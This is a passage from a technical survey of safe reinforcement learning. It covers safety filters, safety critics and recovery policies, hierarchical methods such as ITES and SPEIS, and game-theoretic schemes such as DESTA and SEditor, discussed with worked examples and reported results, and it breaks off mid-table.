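The method scales well. With two walls as well as the ceiling, the filter had to check 312 inequalities instead of 110, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. The number of state variables affects computing time more, because one part of the calculation grows with the cube of that number, though this is still far slower than exponential growth. However, the guarantee needs an exact, deterministic model of the machine, and Yun and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on hardware.

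### Safety critics and recovery policies

When nobody has a good model, the agent can learn which actions are risky from experience. A safety critic estimates the chance of a future violation, usually with a discount:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. The filter rejects an action if its estimated risk is above a threshold.

The discount and the threshold have to be chosen together. With a discount of 0.9 per step and a threshold of 0.2, the filter rejects an action that makes a crash certain only if the crash is at most 15 steps away. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s is then at most 30 metres from the crash and can't stop in time. With a discount of 0.99 and the same threshold, the filter could react 160 steps ahead.

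Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic that errs towards overestimating risk and prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. If the critic rejects an action, the policy draws another, according to *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021). Redrawing is simple but works poorly when the policy rarely proposes anything safe. For example, a driving policy that almost always accelerates will need many draws to propose hard braking. The 2021 paper's method instead stores actions that previously got the agent out of danger and looks up the best one when a similar situation arises.

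In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a task policy that considers only reward and a recovery policy that handles safety. When the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, the recovery policy takes over and chooses actions that lower the critic's estimate of risk. Before the agent starts exploring, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision or take from earlier tasks. These records don't need to include successful attempts at the task. Two later methods, DESTA and SEditor, also use a separate policy for safety.

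The method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times as good as the next best method's in six simulated settings. It was 3 times as good on a real robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. This measure combines success with safety, so it doesn't show how many violations remained. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the protection depends on a correct critic and a recovery policy that reduces risk.

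### Filter in the environment or in the policy

When a filter cuts a proposed speed of 5 m/s to 3 m/s, the learning algorithm must attribute the result to one of the two actions. Recovery RL attributes it to the proposed action. This treats the filter as part of the environment, where proposing 5 m/s makes the robot move at 3 m/s. Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the policy's action is 3 m/s and training accounts for how the filter changes each proposal.

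*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices for filters that substitute the nearest safe action, and proves that the best achievable return is the same for both. Some algorithms also make exactly the same training updates wherever the filter sits. One is A2C, which has a randomised policy and a critic that values states rather than actions. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and improves it by following the gradient of a critic that values actions.

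The filter can map many proposed actions to the same safe action, a problem Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For example, it turns the robot's proposed speeds of 4, 5 and 10 m/s into 3 m/s, so all three produce the same next state and reward. If the best speed is 2 m/s, a policy that proposes 10 m/s receives no signal that 4 m/s would be closer.

If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would assign the same value to every proposed speed above 3 m/s. Real critics are imperfect and often still have some slope there, which can help. If the filter is part of the policy, a small change to a proposal above 3 m/s doesn't change the filter's output, so the learning signal in that direction is zero regardless of the critic's accuracy.

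The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. With a speed limit of 3 m/s and a penalty weight of 1, proposals of 4, 5 and 10 m/s lose 1, 4 and 49 points, so training favors slower proposals. When the filter is part of the policy, designers usually add the penalty directly to the policy's training objective, but this can push proposals only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties, which can move proposals further inside.

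They tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs per method. Without remedies, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the results were similar. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With remedies, at least one version with the filter in the policy always matched or beat the filter in the environment. The penalty critic was the better remedy on three tasks, while the direct penalty worked better on navigation, where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set. Filters in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

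They advise starting with the filter in the environment and moving it into the policy only if the extra return justifies the computation. This seems right, and the case for moving it may be weaker than the results suggest, because they report the best of four penalty weights for each method. On the pendulum, large penalties made the agent with its filter in the environment perform much worse. Alshiekh and colleagues found something similar in a grid world with a moving opponent, where only a version without penalties found the best path. These penalties aren't needed to keep the agent safe, since the filter corrects its actions anyway.

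### Do filters cost performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not lower the agent's return or interfere with learning, although many researchers have assumed that it must. The proof applies to a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest possible feasible region. The best policy under this filter has the same return as the best policy that never fails.

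A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the filtered agent can follow any safe policy and no unsafe one. Any algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one, because the filter is a fixed part of that environment.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside the feasible region, that the environment and filter don't change over time, and that the agent keeps the filter after training. It covers only the return the agent eventually reaches, so learning could still be slower with the filter. It compares the agent with the best policy that never fails, not with policies that risk failure.

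The barrier rule in the robot example isn't perfect in this sense. If the robot can stop instantly, it could safely drive at 5 m/s and cover its 1.5 metres of margin in 0.3 seconds. Under the 20% rule, it takes 2.3 seconds to get within a centimetre of the same point. So the objection is correct about cautious filters, and the drone results support it, since replacing a hand-designed backup with a learned one more than halved the error and left safety at 100%.

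Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, in an obstacle task and a task that rewarded fast driving around a circle. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car could stop safely. This filter allowed no violations in five runs per task. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at a crash. Agents with either filter earned returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter also learned faster, probably because it didn't waste time on actions that led into the wall.

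A policy can perform worse if its safety filter is added only after training. When Yun and colleagues did this with a drone, every episode was still safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse.

### When the filter is wrong or has no safe action to offer

A filter can be wrong without showing any sign of it. If the robot's distance sensor reads 0.6 metres too far, the robot hits the wall after 1.3 seconds even though it follows the 20% rule exactly and the filter still calculates a positive margin.

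The effect of an error depends on which part of the filter contains it. In filters that simulate a backup policy, a badly trained backup usually only reduces performance, because the filter rejects an action when the backup fails in simulation. An error in the simulation, however, can cause a violation. With a safety critic, nothing checks the estimate, so if the critic underestimates a risk, the agent takes it. Such underestimates are most likely in situations unlike the training data. Where a model is available, it therefore makes sense to learn the backup policy and use the model to check it. Designers can also allow for errors by assuming the worst disturbance within some range, as if an opponent had chosen it, but this shrinks the region in which the agent can operate.

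Policies that train behind a filter also tend to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that replaces unsafe actions has to stay on after training, even if the agent was penalized for each correction.

Sometimes no safe action exists. The guarantees for shields, barrier functions and backup policies assume that the machine starts in a state from which it can stay safe. A patch of ice or a pedestrian who steps into the road can put it in a state where it can't, and the search for the nearest safe action then has no solution. The designer has to decide beforehand what the machine should do when this happens. A recovery policy always produces an action, but that action may only be the least dangerous one available. Full braking, for example, still halved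 the impact speed of the car that was already too close to the wall to stop.

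## Dividing decisions between a high-level and a low-level policy

A safety filter can stop a robot from hitting a wall, but it doesn't help the robot find a way around it. On a long task, an agent trained under a constraint often fails by doing almost nothing. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to fix this by splitting the agent into a high-level policy, which sets intermediate targets, and a low-level policy, which chooses the individual actions that reach them.

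### Why constrained agents struggle with long tasks

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is 25. Agents trained with CUP, FOCOPS and SafeDreamer had average costs below 20, but none reached the goal. They kept to the limit mainly by standing still. The reward depended on the straight-line distance to the goal, so an agent had to give up reward at first to get round the wall.

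Estimation errors also build up over longer tasks. Suppose a cost critic overestimates cost by 0.05 per step. Over 500 steps the error adds up to 25, equal to the cost limit, so a harmless route looks as costly as the constraint allows. Over the 20 steps it takes to reach a nearby target, the error is only 1. Errors also build up in learned models of the environment, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. When Gorbov and colleagues trained a single-level agent with such a model, the model diverged if they extended its predictions beyond 10 steps.

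### Options, skills and subgoals

An option is a piece of behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as changing lane. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) gives the standard definition of an option as a triple (I, π, β), where I is the set of states in which the option can start, π is the policy it follows, and β(s) is the probability that it ends in state s. For a lane change, I contains the states with a free lane alongside, π steers the car into that lane, and β becomes 1 once the car is centred in it.

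"Skill" often means the same thing, though some authors add a safety condition or a time limit. An option that lasts k steps and collects discounted reward R has the value

E[ R + γ^k V(s′) ],

where s′ is the state in which it ends and V is the value of continuing from there. The high-level policy can therefore treat a whole option as a single action.

A subgoal is a target state, g′, that the high-level policy sets for the low-level one. At each step, the low-level policy typically receives a reward of −‖φ(s) − g′‖, where φ picks out the relevant part of the state, such as the robot's position. This penalty shrinks as the state gets closer to the subgoal.

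### How risk adds up over a chain of subgoals

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach 20 subgoals in turn, and each carries a 1% chance of a violation. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

If an episode has 20 subgoals and each carries a 1% risk of a violation, the total risk can't exceed 20%, the sum of the separate risks, whether or not the violations are independent. The total could be as low as 1% if the violations always happened in the same episodes. To keep the total at 1%, each subgoal could carry a risk of only about 0.05%.

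The high-level policy can lower the total risk by choosing different subgoals, but only if it can identify which ones the low-level policy reaches safely. Suppose a point just behind a shelf is safe, but the low-level policy hits the shelf on 10% of attempts to get there directly. Going around through three other subgoals, with a risk of 0.5% each, gives a total of about 1.5%. A high-level policy that checks only whether the destination is safe does not distinguish between these routes and will probably choose the direct one. It needs an estimate of ρ(s, g′), the chance of a violation on the way from s to g′, which depends on the low-level policy as well as the map.

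A designer can apply the safety requirement to the choice of skills or subgoals, to how the agent carries them out, or to both.

### Safety in the choice of skill

*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2016) describes an early example, a simulated football striker with three skills: moving to the ball, shooting and dribbling. The high-level policy picks a skill and then samples a risk setting for it. For dribbling, the setting is how hard to kick the ball.

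The agent maximises the probability that its total reward reaches a threshold, instead of maximising expected reward. To make this possible, Mankowitz and colleagues added the reward collected so far to the state, much as Sauté RL later did with the remaining cost budget. In training, the agent receives 1 at the end of each episode if it has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient update then adjusts both the choice of skills and the risk settings, with larger steps for the risk settings. The researchers proved that this procedure converges to a local optimum.

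With 150 steps left and its team losing 1–0, the striker learned to kick hard and attack. It scored about 74 goals in 100 episodes and lost the ball to the goalkeeper 21 times. When its team was winning 1–0, it wasted time, scoring about once and losing the ball 7 times. An agent that maximised expected reward in the losing position scored fewer than 2 goals, because it pursued the small rewards the designers gave for dribbling and moving to the ball.

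The method controls risk but doesn't limit harm. The striker takes more risks when losing because it would miss the threshold if it played cautiously, and a delivery robot with the same objective might drive more recklessly when running late.

### Safety in execution

Safe option-critic puts caution inside each option. It maximises

Q(s_0, ω_0) − ψ E[δ²],

where Q is the expected return from the first state and option, δ is the error in the agent's prediction of value after one step, and ψ sets how much unpredictability matters. Each option therefore learns to avoid actions with erratic results.

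Jain and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms with a slippery patch. Rewards on the patch averaged zero, as on ordinary squares, but varied randomly between −15 and 15. The agent took the shortest path across the patch when ψ was 0 and went around it when ψ was 0.05. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a ψ of 0.10 raised the average score from 2,285 to 2,711. The right setting varied between games, and in Q*bert a ψ of 0.25 cut the score from 16,881 to 298.

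Unpredictability is a poor measure of harm, though. A state that wrecks the robot every time is predictable, so the penalty disappears once the agent has learned that state's value.

Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, use an actual cost limit. Their method, SPEIS, trains a safe policy with a Lagrange multiplier and uses subgoals only as a teaching aid. The training loop is:

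1. Run the safe policy and record its states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Draw a batch of these records. In 80% of them, replace the goal with a state that the agent reached in some run, so that failed runs also supply examples of success.
3. Update the reward critic, the cost critic and the multiplier.
4. Train a subgoal policy to propose a state about halfway to the goal, measured by the number of steps the safe policy needs.
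5. Train the safe policy to maximise Q_r − λQ_c − αD. Q_r and Q_c are the critics' estimates of return and cost, and D is the KL divergence between the policy's actions when aiming for the distant goal and its actions when aiming for the subgoal.

The last term trains the policy to start toward a distant goal with the same actions it would take to reach the halfway point. The agent needs the subgoal policy only during training. The subgoal policy has no cost term, but it learns from the safe policy's experience. Its subgoals ended up further from obstacles than those of a version without safety.

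Angulo and colleagues tested SPEIS on a simulated car in narrow corridors and on four Safety Gym robots. On the harder corridor tasks, which need two tight turns, SPEIS reached the goal 84% of the time and collided 2% of the time. The same type of agent with a Lagrange multiplier but no subgoals never reached the goal and never collided. These figures compare the methods on three of the tasks:

| Task | SPEIS: success / collisions | Subgoals, no safety | Multiplier, no subgoals |
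|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 92.5% / 2.5% | 88.6% / 11.1% | 53.6% / 3.5% |
| Car robot | 74.8% / 5.1% | 75.8% / 23.9% | 56.2% / 4.1% |
| Four-legged robot | 79.2% / 5.8% | 74.1% / 20% | 2% / 10% |

The subgoals account for most of the success, and the multiplier accounts for most of the safety. But learning may not be the best tool for the corridors, since a classical path planner with a full map solved every corridor task without a collision. It did take about 51 seconds to plan each harder task, and its paths often passed very close to obstacles.

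Some methods learn the skills from recorded demonstrations instead. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) argues that a generative model trained only on safe demonstrations may still give unsafe actions a high probability, because such models handle unfamiliar data badly. Its method trains on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, raising the probability of safe actions and lowering that of unsafe ones. On simulated grasping tasks, this produced more successes and fewer violations than earlier skill-learning methods.

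### Safety at both levels

Gorbov and colleagues' method, ITES, constrains both the subgoal and the route to it. It uses a learned cost model to estimate the probability p(s) that a state is safe, and a learned world model to predict the next state from the current state and action.

Every k steps (20 in the maze), the high-level policy chooses a subgoal g′. Training adjusts it to maximise

Q(s, g′) + β_1 p(g′) − β_2 D(s, g′) − λQ_c(s, g′).

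Q is the expected return, D penalises subgoals more than about k steps away, Q_c is the expected cost over the rest of the episode, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Gorbov and colleagues added Q_c after finding that the cost model wasn't enough. The high-level policy had learned to choose safe points that the low-level policy couldn't easily reach, such as those behind an obstacle. Q_c corrects this because it learns from the costs the low-level policy actually incurs on the way to a subgoal.

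The low-level policy maximises its own expected return plus β_3 p(s_n), where s_n is the state that the world model predicts n steps ahead. The algorithm draws n at random between 1 and k − 1, so over many updates it checks the whole route. Adding up the predictions for every step made training unstable.

The full loop is:

1. Take 30,000 random steps and train both models on the results.
2. Run an episode, choosing a new subgoal every k steps.
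3. Update the cost model, using equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, and then the world model.
4. Update the high-level policy and then the low-level policy.
5. From time to time, retrain the network that judges whether a subgoal is within reach, and return to step 2.

The table gives success rates and average costs for two mazes and for a robot arm that pushes an object to a target:

| Method | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | Pushing (limit 25) |
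|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88%, cost 15 | 35%, cost 183 | 42%, cost 13 |
| SafeDreamer | 0%, cost 13 | 0%, cost 216 | 0%, cost 7 |
| CUP | 0%, cost 7 | 0%, cost 104 | 1%, cost 46 |
| FOCOPS | 0%, cost 19 | 0%, cost 141 | 0%, cost 56 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20%, cost 41 | 0%, cost 105 | 0%, cost 51 |

The hierarchy explains much of these large gains in success. In the C-shaped maze, a hierarchical agent with no safety component and another with only a Lagrange multiplier were about as successful as ITES. The benefit of ITES's two models was a 42% reduction in cost. On shorter Safety Gym tasks, the advantage over single-level methods was much smaller.

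The safety results are also weaker than the claim that ITES meets its budget "across seeds" suggests. In the C-shaped maze, the average cost was 15.2 with a standard deviation of 17.3, so some runs probably exceeded 25. In the W-shaped maze, a cost of 183 means the robot spent over a third of a 500-step episode too close to a wall. ITES also isn't safe during early training, because it begins with 30,000 random steps.

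Removing the safety terms from either level made the agent less safe. Without them at the low level, costs varied more, because the robot could break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

### Coordination above, barrier functions below

The low-level policy in ITES tends to be safe, but its safety isn't guaranteed. In *HMARL-CBF* (2025), Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues aim to guarantee safety by building control barrier functions into the low level. They apply this method to groups of vehicles sharing a road.

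Each vehicle's high-level policy picks a skill, such as cruising at its current speed for a fixed distance. The vehicles learn to coordinate using shared information during training, but afterwards each chooses skills from its own observations. At every step, the low-level policy solves a small optimisation problem to find the best action that satisfies the barrier conditions for nearby vehicles and road edges. A neural network tunes the weights in this problem, including how sharply the vehicle reacts as its safety margin shrinks. A skill ends when the vehicle completes it or runs out of time.

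Ahmad and colleagues prove that the vehicles are safe if their actions satisfy the barrier conditions. They make the usual assumptions about barrier functions, including that some action satisfies all the conditions at once, which may not be true for a car blocked on every side.

In a driving simulator, they measured the share of vehicles that reached their destinations:

| Version | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout | Bottleneck | Tollgate |
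|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Skills chosen at random | 94% | 86% | 68% | 65% | 91% |
| No barrier functions | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No hierarchy, safety penalties only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A multi-agent version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had success rates between 0% and 34%. The barrier functions matter most, but when skills were chosen at random, a third of the vehicles still failed to complete their journeys at the bottleneck. The low-level policy also needs good tuning, since success fell to 52% in merging and to zero in every other scenario when the weights were fixed at the edge of their permitted range.

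### Deciding once a second and acting ten times a second

A driver chooses a lane far less often than they adjust the steering. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this difference in timing to a motorway controller. The high-level policy chooses a lane and a target point in it once a second, and these define a smooth path. The low-level policy sets the steering and acceleration ten times a second.

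With two timescales, an instruction can go out of date while the car is still following it. Once a car moving left has crossed the lane marking, "one lane to the left" refers to a different lane. The controller therefore recalculates the path relative to the car every 0.1 seconds.

Both levels check for danger. If the proposed path passes too close to other vehicles, the high level switches to the best path below a risk threshold, or to the least risky one if none is below it. If danger appears later, the low level can shift its action towards that of a conservative rule-based controller. It can also end the current instruction before the full second is up and request a new one.

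These safety checks reduced the collision rate in simulation from 0.07% to 0.03%, with almost no loss of speed. These rates can't be shares of the 100 test episodes, since a single crash would be 1%, and they are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating risk. A single-level PPO agent had the lowest rate, 0.01%, but drove at an average of 8.9 m/s instead of 12.6. Jin and colleagues reasonably call it over-conservative. Still, compared with this simplest alternative, the hierarchy made the car faster but not safer.

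### Behaviour trees that don't undo their own progress

In the methods so far, the agent learns what to do next, whereas a behaviour tree follows rules written by a human designer. For a warehouse robot, the tree might run a "move" controller until the robot reaches an item, then "grasp", then "move" again, then "place". It checks conditions such as "have item" at every step and switches controllers when a condition changes.

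Controllers trained separately can undo each other's work. A "move" controller rewarded only for getting closer to the destination may drop the box, since its reward doesn't depend on holding it. The tree then switches back to "grasp", and the robot can repeat this cycle many times.

Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, number the stages in their intended order and forbid each controller from returning to an earlier one. If Ω_j is the set of states in which the tree runs stage j, the controller for stage i must stay within

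C_i = Ω_i ∪ Ω_{i+1} ∪ … ∪ Ω_J ∪ S,

where J is the last stage and S is the set of states in which the whole task is complete. If every controller obeys this and finishes its own stage in finite time, the robot completes the task. The method learns which actions could eventually lead out of C_i, even if the effect comes later, and blocks them. It trains the controllers one after another, using data from earlier stages to learn the constraint for the next.

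They compared five versions in 1,000 simulated warehouse episodes with a moving forklift:

| Version | Task success | Episodes with a dropped item | Episodes breaking the forklift condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Constraints added after training | 44% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalties in training | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalties in training, constraints added afterwards | 82% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
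| Constraints in training | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the constraints only after training nearly halved the success rate of the unconstrained controllers, while the success rate of controllers trained with penalties barely fell. For example, the unconstrained "place" controller might have learned to drop items from a height and had no other way to finish once the constraint forbade this.

Under the full method, the robot never dropped an item, but it still violated the forklift safety condition in almost a fifth of episodes. This is probably because the robot controls its gripper but not the forklift, whose movements it had to learn to predict. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may not be enough for reliable constraints.

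### The price of a second level

There is good evidence, at least in simulation, that hierarchy helps agents finish long tasks. But hierarchy also gives the designer more to get right. The designer has to write the behaviour tree or define the skills and, for ITES, choose which part of the state counts as a subgoal for each new task.

Training is also less stable, because the result of choosing a subgoal depends on a low-level policy that is itself still learning. Suppose the low-level policy hits a door frame on 10% of attempts early in training and on 0.5% later. A high-level policy that learns from old records will keep avoiding the door. It is more dangerous if the low-level policy learns to move faster and starts clipping the frame, because the high-level policy will keep sending it through the door until the records include enough of the new collisions. A behaviour tree avoids this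 problem, because a person writes its high level and only the controllers learn. But Rietz and colleagues train the controllers one after another, so those trained early can't adapt to what later ones need.

### Does a safe low level make the whole agent safe?

A two-level system stays safe if the low-level policy can keep the machine inside its feasible region whatever command the high-level policy sends. With a perfect filter at the low level, a bad high-level policy could waste time but couldn't cause a violation.

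Weaker guarantees for each subgoal don't ensure that the whole journey is safe. If the low level keeps the expected cost of each subgoal below 2, a journey with 20 subgoals can have an expected cost of almost 40, well over a limit of 25. Only the high level can keep the total within the limit, by choosing fewer or lower-cost subgoals. It is also the only level that can enforce requirements that no single skill can check, such as keeping enough battery charge to get home.

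Skills that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in sequence. A "cruise" skill that ends at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, hasn't broken any rule, but the "stop" skill that follows can't avoid a crash. Safe option-critic doesn't prevent this, because its safety term doesn't affect when an option ends. Jain and colleagues assume that safety is handled within each option. To rule out such handovers, the designer has to require each skill to end in a state from which the next one can stay safe.

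## Separate policies for the task and for safety, treated as a game

A hierarchy divides an agent by level, but a designer can also divide it by objective, training one policy to do the task and another to prevent violations. Recovery RL does this, and its recovery policy takes over whenever estimated risk crosses a fixed threshold. In later methods, the safety policy also learns when to intervene or how much to change an action, often while the task policy is still learning.

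Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, give two reasons for using separate policies. Avoiding harm often depends on the next few steps, whereas reaching a goal can depend on hundreds, so a separate safety policy may have an easier problem and learn it sooner. The safety policy also helps exploration by correcting the task policy's actions so that the agent gets past an obstacle and continues, whereas a penalty teaches the task policy to stay away from it.

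The drawback is that each policy becomes part of the other's environment. If the safety policy starts braking before bends, the best way to drive changes, which in turn changes where braking is necessary. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment, so the problem can be treated instead with game theory, which deals with decision-makers whose best choices depend on each other.

### Best responses and equilibria

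A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several players. At each step every player picks an action, the next state depends on all the actions, and each player receives its own reward. With two players, the expected return of player i depends on both policies, so we write it as V_i(π_1, π_2).

A best response to π_1 is a policy π_2 that maximises V_2(π_1, π_2). In a Nash equilibrium, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then plays a best response, BR(π_1). The leader takes this into account and chooses the π_1 that maximises

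V_1(π_1, BR(π_1)).

Suppose a task policy can drive fast or carefully, and a safety policy can take over at a dangerous bend or not intervene. Each cell below gives the task policy's return, then the safety policy's payoff. The safety policy loses 1 for each expected violation and a further 0.10 if it takes over. When it takes over, the expected number of violations is 0.05.

| | Safety policy takes over | Safety policy leaves it alone |
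|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6, −0.15 | 10, −0.30 |
| Careful | 5, −0.15 | 8, −0.12 |

The task policy earns more by driving fast whatever the safety policy does, and the safety policy's best response to fast driving is to take over. Fast driving with a takeover is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. If the task policy can commit first, it does better by driving carefully, because the safety policy then doesn't take over. The task policy's payoff rises from 6 to 8, and the safety policy's rises from −0.15 to −0.12. Expected violations also rise, from 0.05 to 0.12, but the safety policy still does better because it avoids the penalty for taking over.

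The task policy does better still if it can commit to a mixture. If it drives fast on one journey in six, expected violations without a takeover are 0.15, so the safety policy is indifferent between taking over and not, and by the usual convention it does not. The task policy's average return is then about 8.3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through another game in which the leader's payoff also peaks where the follower is indifferent. A leader that optimises against a safety policy will tend to take as much risk as that policy tolerates. The paper also notes that commitment works only if the follower can observe it.

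### DESTA

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, built a method around a game of this kind. A Task Agent tries to earn reward and a Safety Agent can take control at any step, for a fixed cost. Each step works as follows:

1. The task policy and the safety policy each propose an action.
2. An intervention policy, which belongs to the Safety Agent, chooses between them.
3. The machine carries out the chosen action, a_t, and receives a reward R and a safety cost L.
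4. The agents learn from the result.

The Task Agent maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

and the Safety Agent maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( −L(s_t, a_t) − cI_t ) ],

where I_t is 1 if the Safety Agent takes control at step t and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of an intervention. The Task Agent's reward has no safety term, and the Safety Agent's has no task term. The safety policy is also deterministic, so random exploration stops whenever it takes over.

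To state the intervention condition, let W_in be the expected future cost to the Safety Agent if it takes over now, leaving out the immediate charge c, and let W_out be the expected future cost if it does not. The Safety Agent should take over when

W_in + c ≤ W_out.

Mguni and colleagues say the Safety Agent sees the Task Agent's proposed action before deciding whether to intervene, but in their pseudocode the intervention policy receives only the state. In the driving example, a Safety Agent that sees the proposal can override fast driving and leave careful driving alone, so the Task Agent learns that careful driving returns 8 and fast driving 6. If the decision depends only on the state, proposing a careful action doesn't prevent a takeover, and the Task Agent has no reason to stop proposing fast ones.

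### The intervention cost is a price on safety

Suppose the Safety Agent receives a penalty of 1 per violation and 0.10 per intervention, and intervening leaves 0.05 expected violations. Its expected penalty for taking over is then 0.15. It therefore takes over at a bend where 0.30 violations are expected without intervention, but not at one where 0.12 are expected, even though taking over there would prevent 0.07 violations on average. On a route with 20 bends of the second kind, it would allow an average of 1.4 preventable violations.

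The Safety Agent therefore steps in only where this prevents at least c violations. Dividing its objective by c shows that it minimises

(number of interventions) + (1/c) × (violations),

so setting c to 0.10 is the same as deciding that one violation is as bad as ten interventions. Halving c to 0.05 would make it take over at the milder bend too. DESTA has no cost limit d, so c brings back the problems of a fixed penalty. In the game between a policy and a Lagrange multiplier, the price at least adjusts until the policy meets a limit.

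Setting c to zero doesn't work either, because the Safety Agent could then keep control forever without penalty. Since it earns nothing for the task, it might keep the machine parked. Mguni and colleagues used quite different penalties in different tasks. In a grid world called Frozen Lake, c was 0.1 and the penalty for visiting a dangerous square was 10, so an intervention had to reduce the expected number of dangerous visits by only 0.01 to be worthwhile. In a route-finding task, the penalties were 5 and 100, so the required reduction was 0.05.

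### What the convergence results cover

Mguni and colleagues prove that, for any given task policy, repeatedly updating the Safety Agent's value estimates leads to the best values it can achieve. They also prove that a version of Q-learning, which learns these values from experience, converges with probability one. They extend the result to linear approximations, in which the value estimate is a weighted sum of chosen features. The final error is then at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, or about seven times when γ = 0.99.

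The proofs assume that rewards don't grow too quickly as states become extreme, and that the system is ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't change over time and that one long run is representative of all runs. A robot that can permanently wreck itself doesn't fit that description, and neither does a system in which the Task Agent is still changing. The theorems therefore show only that the Safety Agent can find a best response to a fixed task policy, not that two agents learning together reach an equilibrium.

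The tested algorithm is further from the theory. Mguni and colleagues found that learning the intervention rule from value estimates, as the condition above suggests, was unstable while the values were also changing. They instead trained the intervention policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used neural networks throughout.

### Lunar Lander and Frozen Lake

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. Mguni and colleagues counted a violation whenever the spacecraft drifted more than a set horizontal distance from the centre, and set c to 0.5. They trained each method five times for 100,000 steps and ran 32 test episodes every 1,000 steps. DESTA had a higher score and a lower safety cost than all six alternatives, which included CPO and two methods with Lagrange multipliers. It also had the lowest safety cost during training.

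In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal that gives a reward of 100 only 70% of the time. Unsafe squares carry a safety cost of 1 and dangerous squares a cost of 10. Over 600,000 steps, DESTA learned faster than the alternatives and had the lowest safety cost. A map of its interventions over 1,000 training episodes shows them clustered near the start, where moving down leads into danger but moving right does not.

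Mguni and colleagues published both results as learning curves without final values, so the advantage is hard to quantify. The Lunar Lander task is also an easy test of a trade-off, because a spacecraft that stays near the centre is usually better placed to land.

DESTA also did well with a fixed task policy, which is the setting that matches the theorems. In Mguni and colleagues' route-finding task, the Task Agent was a shortest-path algorithm that ignored danger, and the Safety Agent learned to keep it out of the unsafe zone. A Task Agent that started untrained and learned alongside the Safety Agent did almost as well.

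### Editing an action instead of replacing it

Yu and colleagues criticise DESTA because its two agents hardly cooperate. In their method, SEditor, a task policy proposes an action â, and a safety editor sees both the state and â before it outputs an adjustment Δa. The machine carries out

a = â + 2Δa,

cut off at the limits of what it can do. If throttle runs from −1 to 1, the editor can turn full acceleration into full braking, but an adjustment of zero leaves the proposal alone.

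The task policy maximises Q(s, a), the expected return from the edited action. The editor maximises

λQ_c(s, a) − max(0, Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)),

where Q_c is minus the expected future cost and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The last term is the return that the edit gives up, so the editor can make a large change for free if it doesn't hurt the task. Unlike DESTA, SEditor has a target for the violation rate, and λ adjusts to meet it.

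Yu and colleagues set this target at one violation per 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the rate in the original Safety Gym experiments, and improved the robots' distance sensors to make it achievable. Their score divides a method's task performance by that of an unconstrained agent, then scales it down in proportion if the violation rate is above the target. These are averages over 12 Safety Gym tasks and two racing tasks, with nine training runs each:

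| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SEditor | 1.10 |
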